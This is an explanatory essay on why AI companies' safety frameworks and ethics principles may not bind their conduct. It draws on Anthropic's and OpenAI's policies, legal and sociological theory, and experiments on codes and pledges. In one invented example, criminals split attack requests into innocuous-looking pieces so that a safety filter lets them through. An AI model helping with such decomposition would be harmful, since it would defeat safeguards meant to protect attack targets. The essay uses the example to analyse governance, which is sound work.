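# Why agreement on principles does not constrain practice: the evidence from AI companies' safety commitments

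## Ethics principles and AI companies' safety frameworks

AI ethics principles are short statements of the values that artificial intelligence should serve, such as fairness, transparency or human control. They do not specify actions that anyone must take. Governments, companies and associations wrote dozens of these statements between about 2016 and 2019. Safety frameworks are longer, later documents in which companies that develop AI set out how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. They also set out what the company will do if a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023.

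Critics of AI ethics principles, including the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, argued that people can agree on a value and still disagree about nearly everything it requires them to do, so the agreement binds nobody. The same complaint may apply to AI companies' safety frameworks. Unlike the principles, the frameworks name tests, danger levels and safeguards, but this added detail doesn't necessarily make them binding.

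The Asilomar AI Principles came out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, held in California in January 2017. They include the line that AI systems "should be safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime". Google announced in June 2018 that its AI should "avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias". In May 2019 forty-two countries adopted principles from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states, under which AI should respect human rights and democratic values.

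Hardly anyone objects to any of this. But suppose a bank buys a model to rank loan applicants. Google's sentence does not settle which groups to compare, how large a gap counts as unfair, or what the seller must do on finding one. (Google also listed a few uses of AI that it would not pursue, weapons among them, and there one can at least imagine catching the company out.)

### Company commitments from 2023 onwards

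In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) groups them under "safety", "security" and "trust". For safety, the companies agreed to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. For security, they agreed to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. For trust, they agreed to develop watermarks or similar marks for AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do, prioritise research on harms such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

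Some of these commitments are much firmer than others. It is easy to check whether a company has published a report with a new model, but much harder to show that it has failed to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which is part of the commitment on research. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only generative models more powerful than any then released, so on the day of the announcement they covered nothing that the public could use. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation dealt with substantially the same issues. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from an American privacy group, pointed out that the announcement gave no method of holding the companies to account.

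On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic defined levels of capability and matched each with required safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic has since changed that promise.

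Governments then asked the rest of the industry for something similar. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, as the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones of their day.) Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a policy archive's copy. A signatory must:

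- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain how it chose them
- say how it will find and apply safeguards that keep the risk below those thresholds
- state the process it will follow if a model meets or exceeds one
- "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model at all, if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold

The companies also promised to assign internal responsibility for these commitments and to be open about how they carry them out. But the qualifications give them considerable discretion. Companies assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate", and they may withhold commercially sensitive information if disclosing it would do disproportionate harm. A note at the end says that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify who should be able to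 do so.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers that had published frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Four companies had joined the original sixteen signatories by then, so eight of the twenty were missing from METR's list. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployed models. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development.

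Three of these companies appear often in the evidence, and each uses its own terms. Anthropic still uses the name Responsible Scaling Policy, but version 3.4, in force since July 2026, has four thresholds instead of AI Safety Levels. The thresholds range from help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons to the automation of research. For each threshold, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists Anthropic's own plan in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another.

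OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. "High" means that a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and it requires safeguards before release. "Critical" means that a model opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and it requires safeguards even during development. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version was on the way. OpenAI was still using the old terms on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* placed a model at Critical for the first time, for cybersecurity.

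Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The harm could come from misuse, the automation of AI research, or misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

### How an if-then commitment works

Most frameworks centre on an if-then commitment: if a model reaches a threshold, the company will stop work unless named safeguards are in place. An invented company, Larkfield, might write one like this.

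1. Before every release, Larkfield sets the new model loose on forty simulated company networks and counts how many it breaks into without human help. This is the evaluation.
2. Ten networks or more is the threshold.
3. At or above ten, Larkfield must have a filter that blocks at least 95% of requests for help with an attack, in a trial that an outside firm runs. This is the required safeguard.
4. If the filter falls short, Larkfield does not release the model. This is the consequence.

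Now a new model breaks into thirteen networks. The outside firm sends 1,000 requests for help with attacks, and the filter stops 910 of them, or 91%. This is too low, so Larkfield does not release the model until it has improved the filter and the filter has passed a fresh trial. Larkfield has turned a general aim, "our models should not help criminals", into a measurement, a limit and a required action, which is usually called operationalisation.

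If the model had broken into six networks, Larkfield would have had no obligation beyond running the test. A company whose models never reach a threshold can keep an if-then commitment for years without having to do anything more than test. The informative cases are therefore those in which a model reaches the threshold.

Each step can also fail without anyone noticing. Testers who give the model poor tools may see it break into eight networks when a determined attacker would get it to break into thirteen. Specialists call the effort to bring out a model's full ability "elicitation", and METR found commitments to it in seven of the twelve frameworks. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. If Larkfield writes that it "may delay"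 the release, its framework still includes the test, the number and the filter, but no longer commits the company to a delay.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the same structure using terms from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They pair a measure of danger with a measure of whether the safeguard works. When the danger measure reaches its threshold, the safeguard measure must reach its own, and if it cannot, the company should pause. They also want a safety margin, because dangerous abilities may arrive unexpectedly. Larkfield might therefore require the filter at seven networks instead of ten.

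Real policies are worded less neatly than Larkfield's, but their structure is similar. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model in two cases. In the first, the model's abilities were "sufficiently far" from the thresholds, which was a matter of judgement. In the second, they had passed a threshold, and Anthropic had put its third-level safeguards in place and carried out a follow-up assessment.

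### Seven things to look for in a commitment

A commitment is checkable if someone outside the company can tell from stated evidence whether the company kept it. That depends on seven things: who must act, what triggers the duty, what they must do, by when, what evidence will show it, who can see that evidence, and how the company may change the text. A principle such as "AI should be transparent" specifies none of them. The table checks two promises to publish reports for these seven things. One promise is from the White House list, and the other is from Anthropic's current policy, under which the company issues regular "Risk Reports" on its models.

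| Element | White House reporting commitment | Anthropic's Risk Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Each company that signed | Anthropic; its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report |
| Trigger | A significant new public release, if the model is more powerful than any on release in July 2023 | The calendar |
| Required act | Publish safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and results of adversarial tests | Publish an assessment of the risks and the reasons for going ahead despite them |
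| By when | No date | Every three to six months |
| Evidence | The report | The report |
| Who can see it | The public, apart from details too dangerous to disclose | The public, with redactions; at least 200 employees, in full |
| How the text may change | No procedure | The board approves changes after consulting a separate trust; Anthropic publishes the new version by its effective date and logs the differences |

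Outsiders can check in both cases whether a report was published, and in Anthropic's case they can also tell when one is late. Judging whether the assessment inside is any good depends on who sees the evidence. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". The company decides whether a model is highly capable, and its officers, its board or the trust decide whether the redactions are significant. (The trust can also ask for a review on its own initiative.) An outsider who sees no review cannot easily tell whether Anthropic skipped a required one or none was required. Anthropic also promises to commission a third-party check of its compliance about once a year, but that check covers procedure, not the substance of the decisions.

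Some published safety goals are not commitments. Alongside its Risk Reports, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of planned safety work, and calls the goals in it "not hard commitments but rather public goals". A company can miss such a goal without breaking a promise.

The text changes often. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as current, and it was the ninth version in under three years.

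### Unclear, broken and withdrawn promises

People who say that a company "did not live up to" its framework may mean any of three things. The promise may have been unclear. Larkfield wrote that it would test its models "regularly", and nobody can establish whether once a year is enough. The company may have broken the promise, as when Larkfield wrote that it would test "before every release" and then released a model untested. Or the company may have withdrawn the promise, as when Larkfield deleted the sentence in March and released the model untested in April, which its policy then allowed.

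A small episode from Anthropic's first year under its safety policy involved a missed deadline, a vague definition, and the replacement of a strict rule with a looser one. The company had promised to repeat its evaluations every three months. In October 2024 it reported that it had finished the latest round three days late. It added that the policy had defined the interval ambiguously, and that the new version clarified the definition and lengthened the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. The delay was short and Anthropic judged the risk minimal, but outsiders learned of it because the company chose to report it.

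Unclear, broken and withdrawn promises require different evidence. A reader can identify an unclear promise from the text alone. To identify a broken promise, the reader also needs a record of what the company did, which the company usually holds. To identify a withdrawn promise, the reader has to compare versions of the text.

Counting broken promises alone also gives a skewed result, because the count misses promises that were too vague to test or that a company dropped before it could break them. This makes the companies that wrote the clearest rules and left them in place look worst. Withdrawing a promise can also be justified. The Seoul signatories reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided that they announce the change and give their reasons, and a company that discovers its test measures the wrong thing should replace it. The timing and the reasons matter more than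 the withdrawal itself, especially whether the company rewrote the rule before or after a model came close to triggering it.

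## Arguments that agreement on principles leaves conduct open

By 2019, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published principles for AI, and reviewers had noticed that the lists were similar. The lists also resembled the four principles of medical ethics, which are to respect patients' autonomy, avoid harm, do good, and share benefits and burdens fairly. For example, an expert group advising the European Commission chose respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and "explicability". The resemblance to medical ethics looked promising because the medical principles had influenced hospital policy, doctors' training and the rules for research on people.

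Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that AI developers lacked four conditions that make principles work in medicine. Doctors share an aim and owe legal duties to their patients, belong to a profession with a long history, have tested methods for turning principles into practice, and answer to courts and licensing boards. An AI company could therefore sign a vague code, give up nothing, and still improve its reputation. Mittelstadt was writing about lists of values, four years before the first safety framework, but the four conditions are a useful test for the frameworks too.

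### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Doctors disagree about what health is and how to promote it, but they agree that the patient's interests come first. The law reinforces this with a fiduciary duty, which requires doctors to put patients' interests ahead of their own. AI companies owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders, and they have no equivalent of the patient. Hospitals have budgets and drug companies make profits, but Mittelstadt argued that strict regulation stops them from sacrificing patients to those pressures. He allowed that fear of scandal and the consciences of employees can restrain an AI company, but scandals fade, and employees who object may suffer serious consequences.

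The aims of safety frameworks are less contentious than fairness. No company wants its model to help someone build a biological weapon. Disagreement returns when safety becomes expensive and someone must decide how much risk to accept, and on whose behalf. A company can include others in that decision, as Anthropic does when its board consults a separate trust before changing its policy. But a policy that a company writes for itself gives no fiduciary protection to the public, who bear much of the risk.

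In 1803, the British physician Thomas Percival held that doctors must above all do good and avoid harm. He concluded that patients lose their right to a truthful answer if the truth might kill them, as Beauchamp recounts in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994). Medical ethicists now accept the same two principles but give far more weight to the patient's right to know. Doctors worked out this change over generations, sometimes after atrocities. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and American reforms in the 1970s followed the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated.

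AI developers come from many disciplines and have no shared account of what a good developer does. Companies' safety frameworks could supply part of one over time. When Anthropic disclosed that its testers had left out basic elicitation techniques, it gave other developers a specific mistake to avoid, and professional norms can develop from such disclosures. But the frameworks date only from 2023, and each company still writes its own.

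Medicine has ethics committees, peer review and a stock of earlier cases to help doctors put principles into practice. Doctors rarely invoke the four principles when they choose a treatment, because hospital policies already take them into account. Mittelstadt found no method with a similar record in commercial AI development. He also noted that turning a principle into a norm, and the norm into a technical requirement, takes a new value judgement at each step. Agreement on the principle doesn't justify those later choices. Larkfield, the invented company that tests its models on forty simulated networks, must separately defend its choice of networks, its limit of ten break-ins and its filter's pass mark of 95%. Someone who fully agrees that "our models should not help criminals" could reject all three.

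Safety frameworks contribute most through their methods. But an if-then commitment counts as a proven method only if the test score tracks the real danger, and a company has to show that with evidence from outside the framework's text.

Accountability is harder for a company to provide. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice and lose their licence, whereas a software engineer expelled from a professional association can usually keep working. A company can write penalties for its own managers into a framework, but it needs a contract, a regulator or a court to become answerable to outsiders. Legislatures have begun to attach legal duties to the frameworks.

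Mittelstadt argues by analogy, which doesn't establish that AI development needs all four of the things that helped medicine. Medicine had centuries of professional norms before the Tuskegee study, and they didn't prevent it. Good methods and real accountability might be enough without a shared professional culture. But with good methods alone, the public would have to rely on a company's goodwill when the company's interests conflict with the public's.

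### Agreeing on words and agreeing on cases

Part of Mittelstadt's complaint is that words like "fairness" hide disagreement. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, explained how people manage to agree while so much remains unsettled. He called the result an incompletely theorized agreement, and described three kinds:

- **People agree on a general principle and disagree about cases.** They think murder is wrong and divide over abortion, or favour racial equality and divide over affirmative action.
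- **People agree on a mid-level principle and disagree about both the theory behind it and the cases under it.** They accept that a government may restrict speech only if it poses a clear and present danger. They may still disagree about why, and about whether a particular speech by a member of the Ku Klux Klan qualifies.
- **People agree on a case and on a modest reason for it, and leave the deep theory alone.** They can accept a speed limit of 60 miles an hour, and that it applies to a driver called Jones, without sharing a theory of punishment.

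Sunstein, a law professor, admired agreement on particular cases because it lets judges with very different convictions decide disputes and go on working together. He argued that agreement on a general principle leaves much of the important work to people who took no part in the agreement, "often at the point of application". American legislators, for instance, created large agencies by agreeing that regulation should be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety", and left the agencies to work out what those terms meant.

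AI ethics principles are agreements in general terms, and so is much of the text that companies signed in Seoul. Each signatory decides for itself which risks are intolerable. A weakness of this voluntary framework is that companies define the terms that apply to them. When Congress leaves "feasible" undefined, by contrast, an agency defines it for the companies it regulates.

A finished if-then commitment is more like the speed limit. Larkfield's model broke into thirteen networks when the limit was ten, and the filter failed its trial. Someone who thinks AI threatens human survival and someone who thinks the whole subject is overblown can both agree from these facts that Larkfield may not release the model.

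The US Congress called for the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects after a series of abuses in medical research. The commission worked from 1974 to 1978, recommending local review boards and writing detailed guidelines for research on particular groups of people. Albert Jonsen, who sat on the commission, and Stephen Toulmin, who worked for it, reported in *The Abuse of Casuistry* that its members agreed on what to recommend, but "the one thing they could not agree on was why they agreed". Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that moral knowledge lies mainly in clear cases of right and wrong, which people compare with harder ones in a method called casuistry.

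The commission also published the Belmont Report, which derives informed consent from respect for persons, the weighing of risks and benefits from beneficence, and the fair selection of research subjects from justice. According to a history of ethics commissions from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory bodies, the recommendations rested on these principles. Jonsen and Toulmin's account suggests that the members could agree on the recommendations without them. Both men were defending casuistry, so their memory of the meetings isn't neutral evidence, but it makes it plausible that a diverse group can agree on specific conduct without first agreeing on values. Developers who cannot agree on what "intolerable" means might still agree on whether a particular test result should have stopped a particular release.

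### Filling in the details of a norm

Philosophers have studied the step from principle to practice as "specification". Henry Richardson proposed it in 1990 as an alternative to applying principles mechanically or weighing them by intuition. Specifying a norm means adding detail about who must do what, and in which circumstances, while staying faithful to the original norm.

Beauchamp, who adopted Richardson's idea, illustrated it with doctors who also do research. As doctors, they owe their present patients the best care, and as researchers, they owe future patients new knowledge. One way to specify these duties is to forbid doctors from using their own patients as research subjects. Another is to allow it if the doctor tells the patients about both roles and any conflict between them. Although these rules conflict, both are faithful to the principle that doctors should act for their patients'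 good.

Beauchamp chooses between such rules by looking for the one that best fits the other norms and judgements people have reason to keep. This test rules out some proposals. If Larkfield announced that criminals may use its model as long as they pay, nobody would accept that as a specification of "our models should not help criminals". But the test wouldn't settle whether the limit should be ten networks or seven.

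Specification may also never be complete. Furlan, in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (2024), describes how Beauchamp and his co-author James Childress moved from weighing principles to making them more specific, because weighing had looked arbitrary. Furlan defends the thesis that nobody can write a finite list of all the exceptions to a moral principle. If so, an unforeseen case will eventually arise for every specified rule. Suppose that Larkfield's next model breaks into no networks but writes messages so persuasive that employees hand over their passwords. Larkfield's test would not detect that the model helps criminals.

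### One model under two promises

Lawyers face the same choice when they decide how much of a law to write in advance. They call a command a rule if its content is fixed beforehand, and a standard if someone supplies the content afterwards. "Do not exceed 60 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive with reasonable care" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules usually take more work to create, because lawmakers must work out the answers first. Standards take more work to use, because everyone who acts under them or later judges the act must work out the answers again. People are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out how it applies to them.

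Suppose Larkfield could promise either a standard ("We will not release a model if the risk is unacceptable") or its existing rule, with the limit of ten networks and the 95% pass mark for the filter. The table shows how each applies to three invented models.

| Test result | "Unacceptable risk" | Ten networks and a 95% filter |
|---|---|---|
| Thirteen break-ins; the filter blocks 91% | Larkfield's managers decide | No release |
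| Eight break-ins, one of them into a simulated water company through a flaw nobody knew about | Larkfield's managers decide, and may well hold the model back | Release allowed |
| Eleven break-ins, all through old software that real companies no longer run; the filter blocks 93% | Larkfield's managers decide, and may reasonably release | No release |

For the model in the first row, Larkfield's managers know the score, the launch date and what their competitors are selling. They can argue, perhaps correctly, that the simulated networks had no human defenders and that 91% is better than any rival's filter. An outsider can disagree but can hardly show that they broke the promise. Under the rule, anyone with the two numbers can tell at once whether the company complied.

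In the other two rows, the rule allows the release of a model that most people would want to hold back and blocks one that is probably harmless. Lawyers call a rule underinclusive if it makes the first kind of mistake and overinclusive if it makes the second. Larkfield could add a clause about unknown flaws and another about old software, but by Furlan's argument it would always need more clauses.

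If a driver disputes what "reasonable care" requires, a judge eventually decides. A voluntary framework has no judge by default, so managers at the company that profits from the release decide what "unacceptable" means, after they have seen the test result and before they release the model. A standard therefore constrains an AI company less than the same wording would constrain a driver. A rule also constrains the company less if the company can rewrite it after seeing the result.

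Actual frameworks mix definite rules with judgment calls. OpenAI's duty to have safeguards in place before it releases a "High" model is fairly definite, but someone at OpenAI has to decide whether a model increases the danger "significantly" enough to count as "High".

### When keeping a promise is expensive

A company can fully understand a rule and still break it. Mittelstadt noted that developers work under constant pressure to cut costs and raise profits, and may drop ethical considerations that get in the way. Wijen (2014) writes in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* that firms joining voluntary environmental schemes may similarly be tempted to take the benefits of membership without bearing the costs.

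An invented example shows how competition adds to the temptation. Larkfield has one rival, Brightwater. Both have a model over the threshold and a filter that has failed its trial, and both have promised in precise terms to pause. The table gives each company's profit in tens of millions of dollars, with Larkfield's figure first. These profits account for the company's own losses from any accident, but not for harm to anyone else.

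| | Brightwater pauses | Brightwater releases |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield pauses** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **Larkfield releases** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Brightwater pauses, Larkfield earns 8 by releasing and 6 by pausing. If Brightwater releases, Larkfield earns 3 by releasing and 1 by pausing. Either way, Larkfield earns 2 more by releasing. Brightwater faces the same payoffs, so both release and earn 3, although each would have earned 6 if both had kept their promises. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

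The wording of the promise doesn't change these payoffs, but a penalty for breaking it does. Suppose a company that releases anyway loses 1 in business and reputation. Releasing then brings 7 rather than 6 if the other company pauses, and 2 rather than 1 if the other releases, so both still release. With a penalty of 3, releasing brings 5 rather than 6, or 0 rather than 1, so both pause. Because a company gains 2 by breaking the promise when there is no penalty, the penalty must be larger than 2 to make pausing the better choice.

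Outsiders must also notice the breach. If they have an even chance of noticing, the expected penalty is only 1.5 when the full penalty is 3, which is too small to deter the company. They would need to catch more than two breaches in three. Precise wording helps because people can punish a broken promise only if they can tell it was broken. The expected penalty for breaking a promise not to release a model "if the risk is unacceptable" is close to zero.

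Some companies' commitments include a marginal-risk clause, which lets them judge their own risk relative to what competitors have already released. If such a clause means that the penalty of 3 applies only when the rival is pausing, Larkfield does better to pause if Brightwater pauses (6 against 5) and to release if Brightwater releases (3 against 1). Both pausing and both releasing are then stable outcomes. Each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a false rumour that Brightwater is launching could be enough to make both release.

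The conclusion depends on the numbers. If the prospect of an accident reduced the releasing company's payoffs from 8 to 5 and from 3 to 0, pausing would be the better choice even without a penalty. Real companies also deal repeatedly with the same rivals, customers and regulators, and some of the people who run them care about safety for its own sake. The example therefore shows that a company's willingness to keep a promise to pause depends on conditions outside the text of the promise, not that such promises must fail. Anthropic later cited competition when it changed its own promise.

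### Two kinds of decoupling

Sociologists explain why organisations don't follow their own rules without assuming as much calculation. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organisations adopt departments, policies and procedures because other people regard these as signs of a responsible organisation. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help with the work. But general procedures often don't suit particular tasks. Close inspection would expose the mismatch, so the organisation lets its daily work depart from its official structure, a practice Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

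Meyer and Rowan wrote that organisations maintain the gap by leaving the work to professionals, keeping goals vague, no longer collecting data on results and making inspection ceremonial. Hospitals, they wrote, "treat, not cure, patients", and schools pay little attention to measures of achievement. Outsiders help maintain the gap, since boards and accrediting agencies often accept credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan thought that the people involved usually act in good faith and try to make things work behind the scenes. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall.

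Meyer and Rowan's theory applies best where results are hard to judge. Safety is hard to judge because nobody can observe the catastrophe that a safeguard prevented. A company might publish a framework because governments and customers expect one, and go on making release decisions as before. Anthropic's yearly compliance check, which is limited to procedure, resembles the ceremonial inspection that the theory describes. The resemblance is weak evidence that the check is only ceremonial, since a check on procedures can also catch real failures.

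Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, described a second kind of decoupling, between means and ends, in which an organisation does what its policy requires but the policy fails to achieve its purpose. They considered this more common and more consequential than the gap between policy and practice, now that organisations face demands for accountability. They argued that organisations that measure activities with uncertain effects become more complex internally, reform themselves continually and often divert resources from their main goals.

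Larkfield could keep every promise, and satisfy an auditor, while releasing a model that helps criminals carry out attacks. Suppose it tests every model on all forty networks, the outside firm finds that the filter blocks 96% of requests for help with an attack, and Larkfield releases the model. Criminals then divide each attack into a dozen small requests that each look like ordinary programming. The filter lets them through because nobody included such requests in the trial.

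Wijen argued that making a policy stricter to stop companies from ignoring it can widen the means–ends gap. He studied voluntary schemes, such as labels for sustainably caught fish, whose organisers can't easily observe what each firm does or trace and measure its effects. To stop firms from joining in name only, organisers write uniform rules, attach strong incentives and spread "best practices". But uniform rules suit varied and complicated situations badly, and they discourage members from using their own judgement. Wijen thought organisers could reduce this trade-off by designing rules around the whole system, getting members to adopt the goals as their own, and writing separate rules for special circumstances. His argument is theoretical, and the studies he cites on whether such schemes help have found results ranging from positive to negative.

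For safety frameworks, this means that precision has a drawback. The more exactly Larkfield defines its test, the more easily an outsider can check it, but the more its engineers may concentrate on passing it. Anthropic's frequent new versions could be an instance of the continual reform that Bromley and Powell described, or they could reflect learning in a young field. We can't tell which from the number of versions.

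### In defence of principles

Defenders of principles accept that principles leave conduct open but deny that this is a fault. Beauchamp wrote that the room they leave for judgement "is no imperfection". Principles are the starting point for developing policies, and the people who develop those policies have to take responsibility for them. Principles also exclude some conduct, as the example of the paying criminals showed, and they give people who disagree a common language for their arguments. Mittelstadt himself granted that the AI initiatives could raise awareness and focus public debate on a common set of issues.

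A general agreement may also lead to a more specific one. The American laws that required "feasible" regulation gave companies very little guidance, but they created agencies that could write detailed requirements. Similarly, the Seoul signatories left "intolerable" undefined and promised to publish frameworks that would define it. Most of them had done so by the end of 2025, which suggests that the agreement had some effect, although Anthropic's framework predated the agreement.

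Vague terms can be the right choice when nobody knows enough to write a good rule. In 2023, no one had much evidence about how many simulated break-ins, or which laboratory tasks, would mark a dangerous model. A company that chose a number anyway could have blocked harmless models or, worse, declared dangerous ones safe because they scored below it. Kaplow's comparison of costs supports this argument. Whoever writes a rule has to find the answers in advance, and it can make sense to wait when those answers are unavailable or take a lot of work to find.

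This reply is a good defence of vague wording in an early framework, but a weaker defence of wording that stays vague, because a company can always find something it doesn't yet know. It also matters who interprets the wording in the meantime. A company that admits its ignorance can still name the person who will decide, say what evidence they must publish, and set a date for replacing the vague term. If it does none of this, scientific uncertainty leaves it free to interpret the term as it likes.

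### What the arguments predict about safety frameworks

If these arguments are right, they should show up in what companies write and do:

- Companies that describe the same danger in similar words will choose different tests, thresholds and safeguards, because the shared aim doesn't settle those choices.
- Discretionary language will be most common where a commitment is most expensive. A company will promise firmly to run a test and loosely to delay a release.
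- Companies will keep cheap promises, such as publishing a report, more reliably than promises that cost them a launch.
- If a framework is mainly for display, the company will release documents more readily than it gives outsiders access to the evidence behind them.
- Some failures will happen at companies that followed their rules, and those companies will respond by adding procedures.

If companies' early commitments were vague because the companies knew too little, as the defence of principles implies, they should replace loose terms with definite ones as their tests improve. If the companies were instead protecting their freedom to release models, as the incentive argument implies, they should loosen definite terms as models approach the thresholds. Both changes can occur in the same document, with tests becoming more exact while the duty to stop becomes weaker, so a comparison of versions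 has to track the tests and the duties separately.

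## Experiments and industry comparisons on whether codes change conduct

Researchers have tested in two ways whether a written code changes what people do. Some gave a code or a pledge to people chosen at random and compared them with people who had none. Others compared companies that joined an industry code with companies that stayed out. Random assignment makes the first comparison fair, but the temptations in these experiments are imaginary or tiny. The companies faced real temptations, but they chose whether to join, so members may have differed from the rest before joining.

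### Software developers and the ACM code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and presents it as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, while the others read that it rested on the ACM code and got a short version with a link to the full text. All participants then chose between two actions in each of eleven situations, or answered that they were unsure.

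The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the eleven situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that cut their emissions only during inspections. Of the 49 professionals who had the code, 21 said they would write software to evade a test, as did 21 of the 56 who didn't have it.

This is good evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a modest one. With about fifty professionals in each group, a simple comparison of percentages would usually detect only gaps of roughly 27 points or more. In a situation about collecting user data, 28% of students with the code and 44% of those without it chose the same action, and even that gap wasn't statistically significant. Other situations were too easy to show an effect. For example, nearly every student, with or without the code, said they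 would rather stay late at the office than copy company data to a personal drive. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested a detailed code against a one-line reminder. It also measured only what participants said they would do. McNamara and colleagues list six earlier studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no effect.

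Knowing about a real case may have mattered more. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards had agreed to write the software, whereas 12 of the other 44 had. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the story changed anyone's mind. But it fits Jonsen and Toulmin's view that people reason about right and wrong by comparing a new case with a clear one.

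### Honesty pledges

Participants in the ACM experiment read a code that someone else had written, whereas in experiments on honesty pledges, people make a promise themselves and then get a chance to earn money by lying.

The most famous result in this field failed to replicate. In 2012, five researchers reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. Their evidence came from two laboratory experiments with 161 people in total and a field study of 13,488 car insurance customers, and governments began using the idea. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six further studies with 5,794 people and found no benefit. All five of the original researchers took part. One of the six studies repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235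 people instead of 101.

Kristal and colleagues also noticed in the insurance data that, before anyone signed a form, the cars in one group had already been driven about 15,000 miles further on average than those in the other. This should not happen when researchers assign customers at random. The journal has since retracted the original paper. *Clusterfake*, a Data Colada blog post on research misconduct, says the field study contained fabricated data.

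The failed replication concerned the position of the signature, so it left open whether a pledge works better than no pledge. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in a sorting task, reported their earnings, and paid 35% of the reported sum as a "tax" that went to the Red Cross. They could under-report without punishment, but the researchers knew what each person had earned. One group took no oath, and every other participant took one of 21 oaths that a panel of 44 researchers had proposed and selected. The table gives the results for five of these oaths.

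| Oath | Average share of income reported | People who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| General: "I will provide honest information in this study" | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| General, sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| General, "to earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% | 28.8% |
| General, plus "I understand that misreporting is forbidden in this study" | 89.4% | 21.5% |
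| Specific: honest information "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 89.7% | 18.5% |

Ten of the 21 oaths produced significantly more honesty than no oath, and the specific oath had the best result of all. The general oath was not among the ten. It is tempting to conclude that specific wording beats general wording, and it probably does, but the trial didn't establish this. The specific oath's estimated lead over the general one was 5.2 percentage points. That lead was statistically significant on its own, but not after Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for having compared twenty oaths with the general one. (Among twenty comparisons with no real difference, about one will look significant by luck.)

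Solemn language and appeals to trust or good character added nothing. The oaths that worked best named the act or spelled out the rule. The specific oath also worked better when people had to retype it than when they ticked a box. Shaul Shalvi, a behavioural economist who wasn't involved in the trial, told Scientific American that clear wording seems to help people follow their promises (*Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior*). He also wanted to see the results repeated outside the laboratory.

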